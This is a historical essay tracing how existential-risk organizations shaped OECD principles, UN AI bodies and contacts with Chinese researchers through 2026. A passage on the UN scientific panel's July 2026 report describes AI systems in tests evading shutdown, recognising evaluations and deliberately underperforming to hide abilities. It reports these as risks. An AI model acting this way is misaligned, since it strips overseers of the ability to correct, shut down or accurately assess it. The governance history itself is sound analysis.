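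Companies still have a large part in running PAI. Jerremy Holland of Apple chaired the board in 2025, and Helen King of Google DeepMind and Christina Colclough of the Why Not Lab joined it, according to PAI's *Annual Report 2025*. More recently, PAI announced new board leaders from the BBC's research department, the bank Capital One and the non-profit sector, so the founding companies no longer dominate as they did in 2017. In February 2026, PAI announced a forum on AI governance with JPMorganChase.

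FHI closed in April 2024, so it can no longer be a member. FLI is listed on an old version of PAI's website, which doesn't show whether it is still a member. PAI's current site still lists AI safety as a programme, alongside labour, public policy and others. But the page for PAI's *SafeLife* has only two posts, on the launch in December 2019 and the public ranking of October 2020.

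## Advice to the OECD and the United Nations

The Partnership on AI (PAI) gave its members access to companies but could not commit a government to anything. The OECD and the United Nations work through governments, and both were deciding what to do about AI in 2018 and 2019. The existential-risk organizations started from a weak position at both, with no seat in the OECD's expert group on AI principles and only a written submission at the UN.

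Several years later, both bodies addressed the loss of human control over AI. The early advice may have contributed, but by then governments had many other advisers and AI had changed.

### How the OECD drafted its principles

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee itself drafted the Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the result on 14–15 March 2019.

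Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. All 36 OECD members and six other countries signed up to it, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The text therefore reached far more governments than the Asilomar Principles had, and government delegates made the final decisions about its content.

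The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group.

| Who they came from | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | 33 | Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, who chaired the group |
| Invited experts | 13 | Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind |
| Business | 4 | Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft |
| Trade unions | 2 | Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union |
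| Civil society | 2 | Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Technical community | 1 | Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE |

Nobody in the group came from FLI, CSER, FHI or GovAI, and the OECD lists no one from these organizations among the 17 other people it thanks. Government delegations filled 60 per cent of the places. Companies, unions and campaigners could send people through standing committees, so a small research centre would have needed a place in a government delegation or one of the 13 invitations.

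Long-term concerns could still have reached the group through its members. Clark and Harding worked for companies that hoped to build AGI, and OpenAI had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with FHI and CSER. Karachalios ran the IEEE's standards work while its draft guidelines still had a chapter on superintelligence. But the OECD does not record who proposed what, and nothing in the finished principles suggests that any of them pressed the subject.

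CSER's one recorded contact with the OECD in these months was at the OECD's 2019 Forum, where Whittlestone spoke about AI ethics principles. The committee had approved the final draft some time earlier, so the contact came too late to affect it.

### The safety principle and its revision

The fourth of the OECD's five principles covers robustness, security and safety. Under it, AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in "conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". Developers and operators should keep records that let others trace a system's decisions, and should manage risks throughout its life.

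This product-safety language suits a braking system, whose maker knows roughly how people will use it and how it can fail, better than a system that develops abilities its makers did not expect. None of the five principles mentions AGI, catastrophe or loss of control. In the preamble, governments conceded that the nature of future AI applications "may be hard to foresee", but they concluded from this that people would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it.

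The 2019 OECD text also didn't call for a way to shut systems down. It asked for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which could mean little more than having a person sign off decisions. A month earlier, the AI HLEG had recommended a mechanism for shutting systems down safely. Tallinn was a member of that group, but nobody has connected him with the mechanism, and the group's guidelines were much longer than the OECD text and had more room for such detail.

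The OECD has since revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, replacing the 2019 version's "human-defined objectives" with objectives that may be "explicit or implicit". A central fear about advanced AI is that a system will pursue an aim nobody gave it, and a lawyer could have argued that the old definition did not cover such a system.

The OECD said it made this small change to the definition for technical accuracy and to account for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. According to the OECD (2024), the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the new definition.

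In May 2024 ministers added a clause to the safety principle. According to the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, there should be ways to override, repair or safely retire AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The second phrase covers systems that go wrong without being misused. The clause also requires that these measures work, so a developer whose system could prevent people from overriding it would not meet the requirement.

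This is much closer than the 2019 text to the "corrigible" systems that the IEEE's committee on superintelligence wanted. The phrase "as appropriate" weakens it by leaving room to argue about when a system needs such a mechanism.

In its official account, the OECD does not credit the existential-risk organizations for the clause, though they would have liked it. It attributes the changes to developments in technology and policy. In December 2023 it sent governments a questionnaire whose questions about the risks of advanced AI came from a survey for the G7's Hiroshima Process, in which seven large democracies discussed generative AI. The clause may also have come from the AI HLEG's guidelines or from the common engineering practice of fitting machines with an emergency stop. The only evidence for crediting FLI or GovAI is the order of events.

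### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The OECD's committee thought the expert group of 2018–19 had worked well. According to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), the committee agreed in July 2019 to create a standing network of experts, which first met in early 2020. In July 2023 the OECD added an Expert Group on AI Futures, and this time several members came from the existential-risk organizations.

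The new group had 54 experts from at least 21 countries, according to the OECD (2023). Its three chairs were Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had signed the Asilomar Principles, and Michael Schönstein, a German official. The list for the first meeting includes:

- Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI
- Markus Anderljung, head of policy at GovAI
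- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then interim director of CSER
- Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who worked at FHI
- Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy

The existential-risk organizations had held no seats in the earlier group, so these places did not carry over from it. Only Schönstein, Marko Grobelnik, Osamu Sudoh and Pam Dixon sat in both groups, and none of them came from an existential-risk organization.

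A more likely explanation is that ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and a group on the future of AI needed people who had already studied the subject. FLI had also attracted worldwide attention in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. This explanation supports part of the case for starting early, since the organizations had expertise ready when officials wanted it, although they could have acquired that expertise without joining any committees.

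At the first meeting, members broadly agreed that international agreements were needed to manage AI's harms. They disagreed about the potential for AGI, whether it could threaten human survival, and how much time to spend on it compared with the effects of narrower systems. Some thought governments tended to regulate hypothetical harms too early.

The AI HLEG had been divided over AGI too, and Virginia Dignum, one of the objectors there, also took part in this group. The new group had an easier task because its members did not yet have to agree on a text. They preferred to record their differences rather than force a consensus, so nobody had to endorse a view they thought absurd. One member suggested that narrowing the disagreement about existential risk would itself help governments to act.

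The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what, so outsiders cannot tell whether Aguirre or Ó hÉigeartaigh persuaded anyone, or how critics such as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute replied. The OECD adopted its new definition four months after the meeting and the override clause six months after that, but its account of the revisions does not mention the group.

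### A proposal for three UN bodies

In July 2018, the UN Secretary-General appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Seven researchers, four from CSER and three from GovAI's team at FHI, sent the panel a plan for governing AI internationally. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues began *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* with a version of the bridging argument, writing that near-term and long-term problems were "intricately intertwined", that long-term effects "could dwarf other concerns", and that governments should deal with both kinds of problem together.

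They listed three long-term problems and eight near-term ones, including biased algorithms, cybercrime and surveillance. The last long-term problem was "high-level machine intelligence", an AI system that performs as well as an average human, without help, on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. They warned that such a system "could cause catastrophic damage either by accident or strategic misuse" if its values did not match those of wider society. CSER avoided the subject of AGI in its comment on the EU guidelines at about the same time, so its researchers were evidently willing to raise it with only some audiences.

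Kemp and his co-authors proposed three bodies:

1. *A coordinator of international AI law.* Existing treaties on shipping, road traffic and cybercrime already affected AI, but each had its own members and purposes. The coordinator would connect them and encourage new treaties where none existed, as the UN Environment Programme had done before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer.
2. *An intergovernmental panel on AI.* It would measure progress, forecast AI's effects, publish an assessment every three years and produce quick reports on urgent subjects.
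3. *A UN AI research organization.* Governments would pay for it to build AI in the public interest. It could also do basic research in the safest conditions possible.

They suggested modelling the whole arrangement on the International Labour Organization, in which employers and workers vote alongside governments.

None of the three bodies would have had explicit responsibility for high-level machine intelligence. The panel came closest, because it would have examined AI's future abilities across cognitive and economic tasks, the two measures used in the definition. A government could have supported the panel out of concern about jobs and still received early warning of AGI. The research organization is harder to reconcile with the researchers' own worries, because it would have improved AI techniques as well as channelling talent into cooperation, and the submission does not discuss whether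 a new public laboratory might speed up a race.

The idea of a panel was not new either. Canada and France had announced an International Panel on AI in December 2018, and Kemp and colleagues welcomed it. They wanted to see how it gathered information and, if it succeeded, wanted it to become "truly intergovernmental" and to cover weapons. Their proposed name also closely resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had assessed climate science for governments since 1988.

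### What the High-level Panel recommended

The United Nations' High-level Panel published *The Age of Digital Interdependence* in June 2019. Its 11 recommendations cover subjects from mobile banking to cybersecurity, and only one, 3C, is mainly about AI.

| Proposal from CSER and GovAI | Closest recommendation, June 2019 |
|---|---|
| Coordinator of international AI law | Consultation on better ways to cooperate on digital technology in general |
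| Intergovernmental panel on AI | None |
| UN AI research organization | A platform for sharing data and other digital public goods |
| Governance of high-level machine intelligence | Human accountability for "autonomous intelligent systems" |

The High-level Panel recommended none of the three bodies. It featured CSER's paper at an online town hall, but its recommendations contain nothing distinctive to that paper.

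Recommendation 3C is a respectable list of near-term safeguards: people should be able to explain a system's decisions, auditors should check AI against engineering and ethical standards, and machines should not make life-and-death decisions. FLI, like many governments and charities, had campaigned for something close to the last of these, and most AI principles of the period included explanation and accountability. The recommendation would apply to very capable systems as well as simple ones, but it includes no way to explain a system that its developers do not understand.

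The panel's mandate partly explains the result. The Secretary-General had asked it about digital cooperation as a whole and the UN's development goals, at a time when more than half the world's people lacked affordable internet access or barely used it. It would have been a lot to ask the panel to recommend three new institutions for AI alone.

### FLI as co-champion

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then became a co-champion of recommendation 3C. According to its *Global AI governance at the UN*, FLI took this role by invitation, together with the governments of France and Finland, UNESCO, the UN's data unit Global Pulse, and the office of one of the Secretary-General's special advisers. The group recommended an advisory body on global AI cooperation with members from many sectors. The Secretary-General included the idea in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020.

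This is the best-documented link between these organizations and the UN's later work on AI. The three tasks FLI lists for the advisory body match those in the UN's own summary of the Roadmap almost word for word. FLI also described itself as a champion when it wrote to the Secretary-General's technology envoy in 2023, and his office would have known if this was untrue.

It is unclear from the joint recommendation what each partner contributed. France was already building a panel with Canada and had its own reasons to want international institutions for AI. UNESCO was preparing its own recommendation on AI ethics. The Roadmap might well have included the advisory body without FLI's involvement.

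The tasks were to build the world's capacity to develop and use AI, make global discussions more representative, and apply AI to the UN's development goals. None of them concerns long-term risk. In its summary, the UN calls for "safe" AI only as part of a list that also includes "trustworthy", "human rights-based" and "sustainable". If FLI asked for a mention of advanced AI, it did not get one. It did help to obtain a body in which somebody could raise the subject later.

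### The advisory body and the scientific panel

The UN took more than three years to create that body, forming the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) traces the body back to the Roadmap, so its connection to FLI's recommendation is documented. But the delay suggests that the proposal's supporters were not enough to make it succeed, and the excitement and alarm that followed ChatGPT probably helped.

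Jaan Tallinn was a member of the advisory body, serving in a personal capacity like the other members. Its final report presents a "majority consensus" and does not record who argued for what. In the summary, the members listed bias, surveillance, disinformation, threats to peace and energy use among AI's risks. They also wrote that nobody understood AI well enough to control its outputs fully or predict its development, and they wanted global rules to prevent arms races and a "race to the bottom" on safety. Tallinn would have agreed, but by 2024 many people with no connection to him held the same views.

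The advisory body made seven recommendations. It proposed a small AI office within the UN Secretariat to act as the "glue" between its other proposals. The office would be similar to the coordinator that CSER and GovAI had wanted, but more modest. The body also recommended an independent scientific panel and named the IPCC and the UN committee that studies the effects of atomic radiation as models. The OECD, which had commented on the interim version, calls the final report a "key basis" for the UN's Summit of the Future that September.

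At the summit, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating a scientific panel. FLI had sent comments on the Compact and collected the views of 25 organizations. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, according to Onmanorama, an Indian news site.

The result resembles the proposal of 2019 in outline, but the details differ.

| | CSER and GovAI's proposal, 2019 | Scientific panel, created in 2025 |
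|---|---|---|
| Members | Eventually "truly intergovernmental" | 40 experts who take no instructions from governments |
| Regular reports | Every three years | Every year |
| Other reports | Quick assessments of special subjects | Thematic briefs |
| Work on AI itself | Measurement and forecasting | Assessment of existing research |
| Weapons | Included | Excluded, with all other military uses |

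The 2019 paper and the UN panel share regular assessments with special reports in between, but the IPCC has both features, and anyone designing a similar panel would probably copy them. The UN panel lacks the two changes that Kemp and his co-authors wanted to make to the Franco-Canadian panel. Its members are experts instead of government representatives, and the General Assembly explicitly limited it to non-military uses. If UN officials had worked from the 2019 paper, more of its distinctive proposals would probably have survived. The researchers anticipated the panel by six years, which reflects well on their judgement, but there is no evidence that they caused it.

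### Loss of control in the report of July 2026

Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It first met in March 2026 and held more than 60 online meetings before it published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. Tallinn, Aguirre, Anderljung and Ó hÉigeartaigh are not members. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, so none of the existential-risk organizations' main funders paid for it. Bengio had signed the Asilomar Principles, but governments had plenty of other reasons to choose him, including his reputation as one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

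The panel treats loss of control as a present concern. Its summary includes the statement that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". The reasoning behind this, spread over several sections, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI "agents", which can use software and carry out long tasks, act with less and less human oversight. The more freedom people give them, the greater the risk of losing control of one.
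2. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
3. Some can recognize when they are being tested. A system that can also deceive people could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, so a good test result is less reassuring than it looks.
4. AI is doing more of the work of building AI. Developers reportedly use it to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. Systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control.

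This is recognizably the argument of the IEEE's 2016 chapter on superintelligence and of the Asilomar principle on self-improving AI, but the panel had experiments to support it. Most of the work the panel cites on deception and on AI systems recognizing when they are being tested dates from 2024 and 2025, so it was not available to the AI HLEG.

Mark Coeckelbergh sat on both the AI HLEG and the panel. In 2019 the AI HLEG put AGI in a footnote. Seven years later the panel discussed loss of control in the main text of a report that its members broadly endorsed. Better evidence is a more convincing explanation for this change than better lobbying.

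The panel is still cautious. It gives no probability for loss of control and lists it with bias, deception and flattery among the ways AI can depart from what people want. It warns of "catastrophic outcomes" but does not mention extinction in its passages on control. The chairs went further in statements the United Nations (2026) released with the report. Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high. Onmanorama attributed Ressa's warning to the report, which made the panel sound more alarmed than it was.

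The panel cannot prescribe policy. It concluded that institutions designed for older software do not suit AI agents, and that society needs to avoid deploying systems capable of catastrophic harm. It did not call for a ban, a licence or a limit on training. Its first full report is due in 2027.

The clearest evidence of the existential-risk organizations' influence is in the footnotes, which show exactly what the panel used. The panel cites *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to support its statement that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped. One of the paper's four authors, Stuart Armstrong, worked at FHI. The panel also cites a GovAI paper on the risks of releasing powerful models openly, and PAI's 2023 guidance for developers. These are three of 386 references. As with SafeLife, the organizations influenced the question of control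 through published research.

The panel relies on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, when it introduces loss of control as an alignment problem. Governments commissioned the report series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio also chairs it. The report is a more direct source for the panel's views on control than anything CSER, GovAI or FLI sent to the UN between 2018 and 2020. It is also connected to the earlier organizations through Carina Prunkl, who used to work at FHI.

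## Work with Chinese institutions

China does not belong to the OECD, and Baidu, the only Chinese member of the Partnership on AI (PAI), had left by June 2020. So researchers who feared an AI race mostly tried to reach Chinese developers and officials through Chinese academics. Between 2018 and 2022, people from Cambridge, FHI and FLI met Chinese scientists at conferences. Cambridge researchers also opened a joint centre with a Chinese institute and wrote a paper with two scholars in Beijing.

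Chinese researchers were also writing AI principles. The best-known set came out a month after the EU's expert group moved AGI to a footnote, and it includes a clause on AGI and superintelligence in its main text.

### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research organization, released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences backed them. An industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also backed them, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

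Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Cambridge's CFI describes him as also leading a project that works towards AGI by imitating the brain.

Seven of the 15 principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. European readers would have been familiar with many of them, such as respect for privacy and dignity, less discrimination, and systems that people can explain and audit. Less common aims included making AI benefit nature as well as people, and having countries and companies cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race".

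The last principle, "long-term planning", calls for continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence", AGI and superintelligence. It also calls for considering "strategic designs" so that AI will always benefit society and nature.

| | Asilomar, principles 19–23 (2017) | Beijing, "long-term planning" (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems named | Advanced AI, self-improving AI, superintelligence | Augmented intelligence, AGI, superintelligence |
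| Danger | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | "Potential risks" |
| What people should do | Plan in proportion to the expected impact; strictly control self-improving AI | Encourage research; consider strategic designs |
| Strongest verb | "Must" | "Should" |
| Who should benefit | All humanity, not one state or organization | Society and nature |
| Supporters | Individual signatories | Universities, research institutes and an industry league |

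The Beijing clause is much weaker than the Asilomar one. A developer could comply by praising someone else's research, and the clause doesn't require stricter treatment of self-improving systems. But institutions supported it, whereas the research leaders at Asilomar signed only as individuals. TechNode (2019), a news site that covers Chinese technology, wrote that the principles looked bland but moved the global discussion forward.

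Three weeks later, a committee advising the central government issued its own list of eight principles, which AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reproduces. Zeng was also one of the main drafters of this list. The last principle calls in part for continued research on the risks of more advanced AI in future, but the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" no longer appear. As before, the more official text left out the most explicit wording, but this time it kept the general idea.

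### Where the long-term clause came from

Zeng had certainly read the Asilomar Principles. Five months before the Beijing text, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, compared 27 sets of principles, including Asilomar's and OpenAI's charter. They started with ten topics, one of which was AGI and superintelligence, and chose keywords for each. A program called word2vec then suggested related words. It represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the company the word usually keeps, and scores two words by the angle between their vectors:

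similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The three researchers read down each list of suggested words, stopping at the first obviously unrelated one. They used a generous test, counting a topic as covered if any of its words appeared once. They also warned that word matches can be misleading. "Race", for example, means competition in the Asilomar list and ethnicity in a trade union's.

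Even on this generous test, most of the 27 documents did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Zeng and his co-authors recommended "long-term strategic design" for both, so that people could prepare for the risks. The Beijing clause repeats this idea and some of the wording, so Zeng's paper is its closest known source.

In January 2019, Zeng debated possible paths to AGI with Nick Bostrom, Yoshua Bengio and Irina Higgins of DeepMind at an FLI conference on AGI in Puerto Rico, according to the programme in Gronlund's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019).

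Chinese scientists were already thinking about superhuman machines before these contacts. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun, who later headed BAAI. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" that could surpass people and improve itself. He hoped humanity would merge with it, though he admitted it was too early to know "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, so Huang may have known its argument, but his own conclusion was much more cheerful.

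In their paper, Zeng and his colleagues also recommended moving from "human-centered" principles to "harmonious" ones that treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". This recommendation had no counterpart at Asilomar.

Zeng probably used Western documents to find a gap and filled it with his own ideas. FLI deserves some credit for publishing a list he could study and for inviting him to Puerto Rico. There is no evidence that anyone at FLI, CSER or FHI suggested the clause, and given his own research, he might well have written it without them.

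Brian Tse of FHI, in turn, adapted a slogan of Chinese diplomacy for the title of his talk in Puerto Rico, "Towards a global community of shared future in AGI". The same slogan appears, in a slightly different translation, in the opening lines of the Beijing Principles.

Not everyone at the Chinese Academy of Sciences shares Zeng's worries. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) considers the idea of AI as a dangerous new species largely Western. He points to Confucian, Islamic and African traditions in which powerful beings appear without threatening human survival. These traditions may explain why some audiences find the idea strange, but they don't show whether people could control such a system. The fear also exists outside the West. Zeng said in 2024 that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants.

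### Conferences, a joint centre and studies of China

The Puerto Rico conference seems to have had a stronger Chinese presence than Asilomar. Huang sat on a panel about whether to build superintelligence. Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank with a centre at Peking University, discussed cooperation between governments, and Jason Si of Tencent discussed cooperation between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists two more people from Tencent, both from its research institute. They worked on law and ethics and probably had little part in deciding what the company built.

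The main institutional link was the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance. Its founders announced the plan in April 2019 in the centre's *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance*, and opened the centre in Beijing on 4 November. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, guests at the opening included the British embassy's head of digital policy and a deputy director from a research centre at China's science ministry.

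The formal British partner was Cambridge's CFI, but people from CSER were central to the project. Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, signed the agreement for CFI and ran the joint centre with Zeng until 2021, when Ó hÉigeartaigh took his place.

The centre's modest activities consisted of joint workshops, talks and, from 2021, a series of translations. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng organized the December 2021 workshop and chaired the next one, held on 9 December, according to CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023).

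At Oxford, FHI focused more on explaining China to people who could not read Chinese. Jeffrey Ding translated many Chinese documents on AI. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 report for FHI, he compared Chinese and American hardware, data, research and companies, and concluded that China trailed in every area except access to data. Tse translated OpenAI's charter into Chinese.

Ding and his FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong also contributed to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020), a white paper on how the great powers might coordinate over AGI. It grew out of a 2018 meeting at the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit. Its other authors included Jessica Cussins of FLI and Peter Eckersley of PAI.

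Research of this kind is useful even if cooperation fails, because an official who wants to compete with China needs an accurate estimate of Chinese capabilities as much as one who wants a treaty. Researchers can also do this work without permission from a Chinese partner.

### Misunderstanding as a cause of mistrust

The joint centre's most substantial product was *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), a paper that followed a two-day workshop in July 2019. It argued that people usually underestimate how much misunderstanding undermines trust, relative to fundamental disagreement. Its five authors included Zeng and Peking University's Zhe Liu.

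The claim here is only that people underrate misunderstanding, so it could be true even if real disagreement caused most of the harm. But the paper gives many examples of misunderstanding and few of disagreement, so a reader could easily conclude that misunderstanding is the main problem.

Their best example is a phrase in China's 2017 national AI plan, which set a goal for 2030 that some translators rendered as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" and others as "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Chinese has no word for "the", so the translator has to choose. The softer version came partly from Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat who had a reason to prefer it. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that by 2030 "they will dominate the industries of AI", and added that the Chinese government had said so.

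The paper gives three other examples:

- *Privacy.* Many Westerners assume that China hardly protects personal data, but its police ministry banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet privacy standards. Chinese observers, for their part, often judge the West by the United States and miss Europe's stricter rules.
- *Social credit.* Western reports described one system that would score all 1.4 billion citizens. Scholars instead found a patchwork of separate schemes, with most scores coming from financial institutions.
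- *Spending.* Widely quoted American figures for China's public investment in AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

Language makes such errors more likely in one direction, because most Chinese researchers can read English while few Western researchers can read Chinese.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors thought countries could reasonably set different rules for some uses of AI, such as medicine, because cultures weigh the trade-offs in health care differently. They considered common rules essential for some military uses, where automated responses could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, and for systems that one region builds and another uses. They expected safety and security to be the easiest place to start, since every society values them.

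Countries can also agree on a rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". Western and Buddhist thinkers, for example, disagree about how special human beings are but can both support human rights. Critics object that such agreements may be too thin to mean much. The paper's response is that a rule with several independent justifications is sturdier than a rule with one.

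They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can agree without sharing an ethical theory, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. This precedent works against their argument because the leading AI powers, unlike the countries that joined the treaty, have a lot to give up.

They recommended that researchers run joint projects, such as comparing each society's hopes and fears about AI. They also recommended translating important documents in both directions, rotating major conferences between continents, and setting up exchanges for doctoral students and recent graduates. Apart from visas, these steps did not require government agreement.

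The paper discusses advanced AI mainly in its final pages. It notes that superintelligent systems might pose catastrophic risks, which would make agreement on shared values much more urgent. Most experts expected such systems to be decades away, but building the necessary relationships could take decades too. For someone worried about extinction, this was the main reason to start by working on conference locations and translations.

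### Conflicts that translation cannot settle

Even if every mistake in the paper were corrected, an American official who understood the 2017 plan perfectly would still see a rival trying to lead in a technology with military uses. The United States cited the military uses of advanced chips when it restricted their export to China in 2022, and a better translation would probably not have changed that decision.

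Ó hÉigeartaigh later gave his own explanation, based more on interests. In Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, he said that any race was really between American technology companies, and worried that they used China to justify moving too fast. Explaining the facts to a company won't help much if it is repeating a false story for profit.

Some disagreements are also about values. The paper mentions the tracking of China's Uighur minority as a source of mistrust, in the same sentence as American software for immigration control and criminal risk assessment. People who object to that tracking do so because of their values, not because they misunderstand it. The authors accept that deep differences will remain over the relationship between the individual and the state, and over ties between civilian and military research. They leave power and political tension largely to future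 work, although these may be the biggest obstacles.

Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who advises on AI policy, gives a more political explanation for weak cooperation in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He blames geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He does not list misunderstanding as a cause, but his first suggested remedy is to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries.

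The paper gives examples but does not measure how much mistrust came from each cause, so its claim about misunderstanding is plausible for particular episodes but unproven as a general account. Its argument that countries can cooperate on safety without sharing other values is stronger, and Xue makes much the same case.

### Surveillance and the question of who speaks for China

The objection that independent members make a weak ethics body look respectable is stronger when the partner belongs to an authoritarian state. Gabbott, who is sympathetic to the 2020 paper, points out that the Beijing Principles promise respect for privacy, dignity and freedom, while China uses AI to watch its minorities. A British university that helps celebrate such principles may make the promise look more credible than it is.

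The paper replies that two academics can work together even if each strongly criticizes the other's government. This is less true in Beijing than in Cambridge. Logogram observes that experienced people in China generally avoid stating views that conflict with the Communist Party's guidelines. The two sides were therefore not equally free to criticize, and a joint paper was likely to be gentler than one Cambridge wrote alone.

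A better defence is that the cooperation was narrow. The centre's published list consists of workshops, talks, translations and a paper, none of which would help anyone build a surveillance system. Refusing to hold the workshops would not have protected any Uighurs either. The remaining harm was to the centre's credibility, and its British members could limit that by saying plainly elsewhere what they could not easily put in a joint paper.

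The second worry was that friendly professors might have no influence, or might be saying what foreigners wanted to hear. Logogram accepts that some experts may talk about safety mainly to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. But many of the statements it examines were made in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and weren't publicized abroad, so they were unlikely to be meant to deceive foreigners. It also argues that experts can meaningfully influence policy before the leadership has made up its mind.

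Huang has often warned about advanced AI, but Logogram finds that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research.

Zeng sat on China's national committee for AI governance and helped write the national principles, so he was closer to government than most of the Western academics he was meeting. He advised officials but could not commit them to anything.

Ó hÉigeartaigh answered Gabbott with a comparison to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met during the Cold War. On this view, it is enough that a contact can explain the other side's thinking when the government eventually wants to know, even if he does not speak for the government now.

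### The contacts in 2026

The joint centre seems to have faded. Its list of activities ends in 2021, although the annual workshops continued until at least December 2022. The personal contacts held up better, largely because Zeng became more important. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and as a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, where he served with Jaan Tallinn. The podcast host Daniel Faggella reports in *Yi Zeng* that Tallinn named Zeng as that body's source of good ideas about AGI.

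FLI's contacts also helped its campaigns. Zeng and Huang, who had been in Puerto Rico in 2019, both signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. Huang later said he would rather build stronger shields than blunt the spear, so his support for slowing down did not last.

At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. The panelists were Zeng, Xue, Max Tegmark of FLI and the computer scientist David Krueger. All except Xue had been on the programme in Puerto Rico seven years earlier. This is good evidence that the relationships lasted, though Sanders already shared their concerns and so was easy to convince.

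Tse left Oxford and founded Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety. The company published the 2024 interview in which Zeng compared humans to ants.

Other organizations developed the contacts closest to government. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has run talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Chinese and US leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. FLI, CSER and FHI are not known to have contributed to that decision, and security scholars with links to both governments were better placed to prepare for it.

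### Chinese officials on loss of control

By 2026 Chinese leaders were using language similar to that used at Asilomar. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects the main statements. In July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity warned of a trend towards "recursive self-improvement" whose speed and direction might exceed human control. It also listed deception and disobedience as risks. MIRI wants international limits on advanced AI and chose quotations that make China look willing to accept them, but the statements are public.

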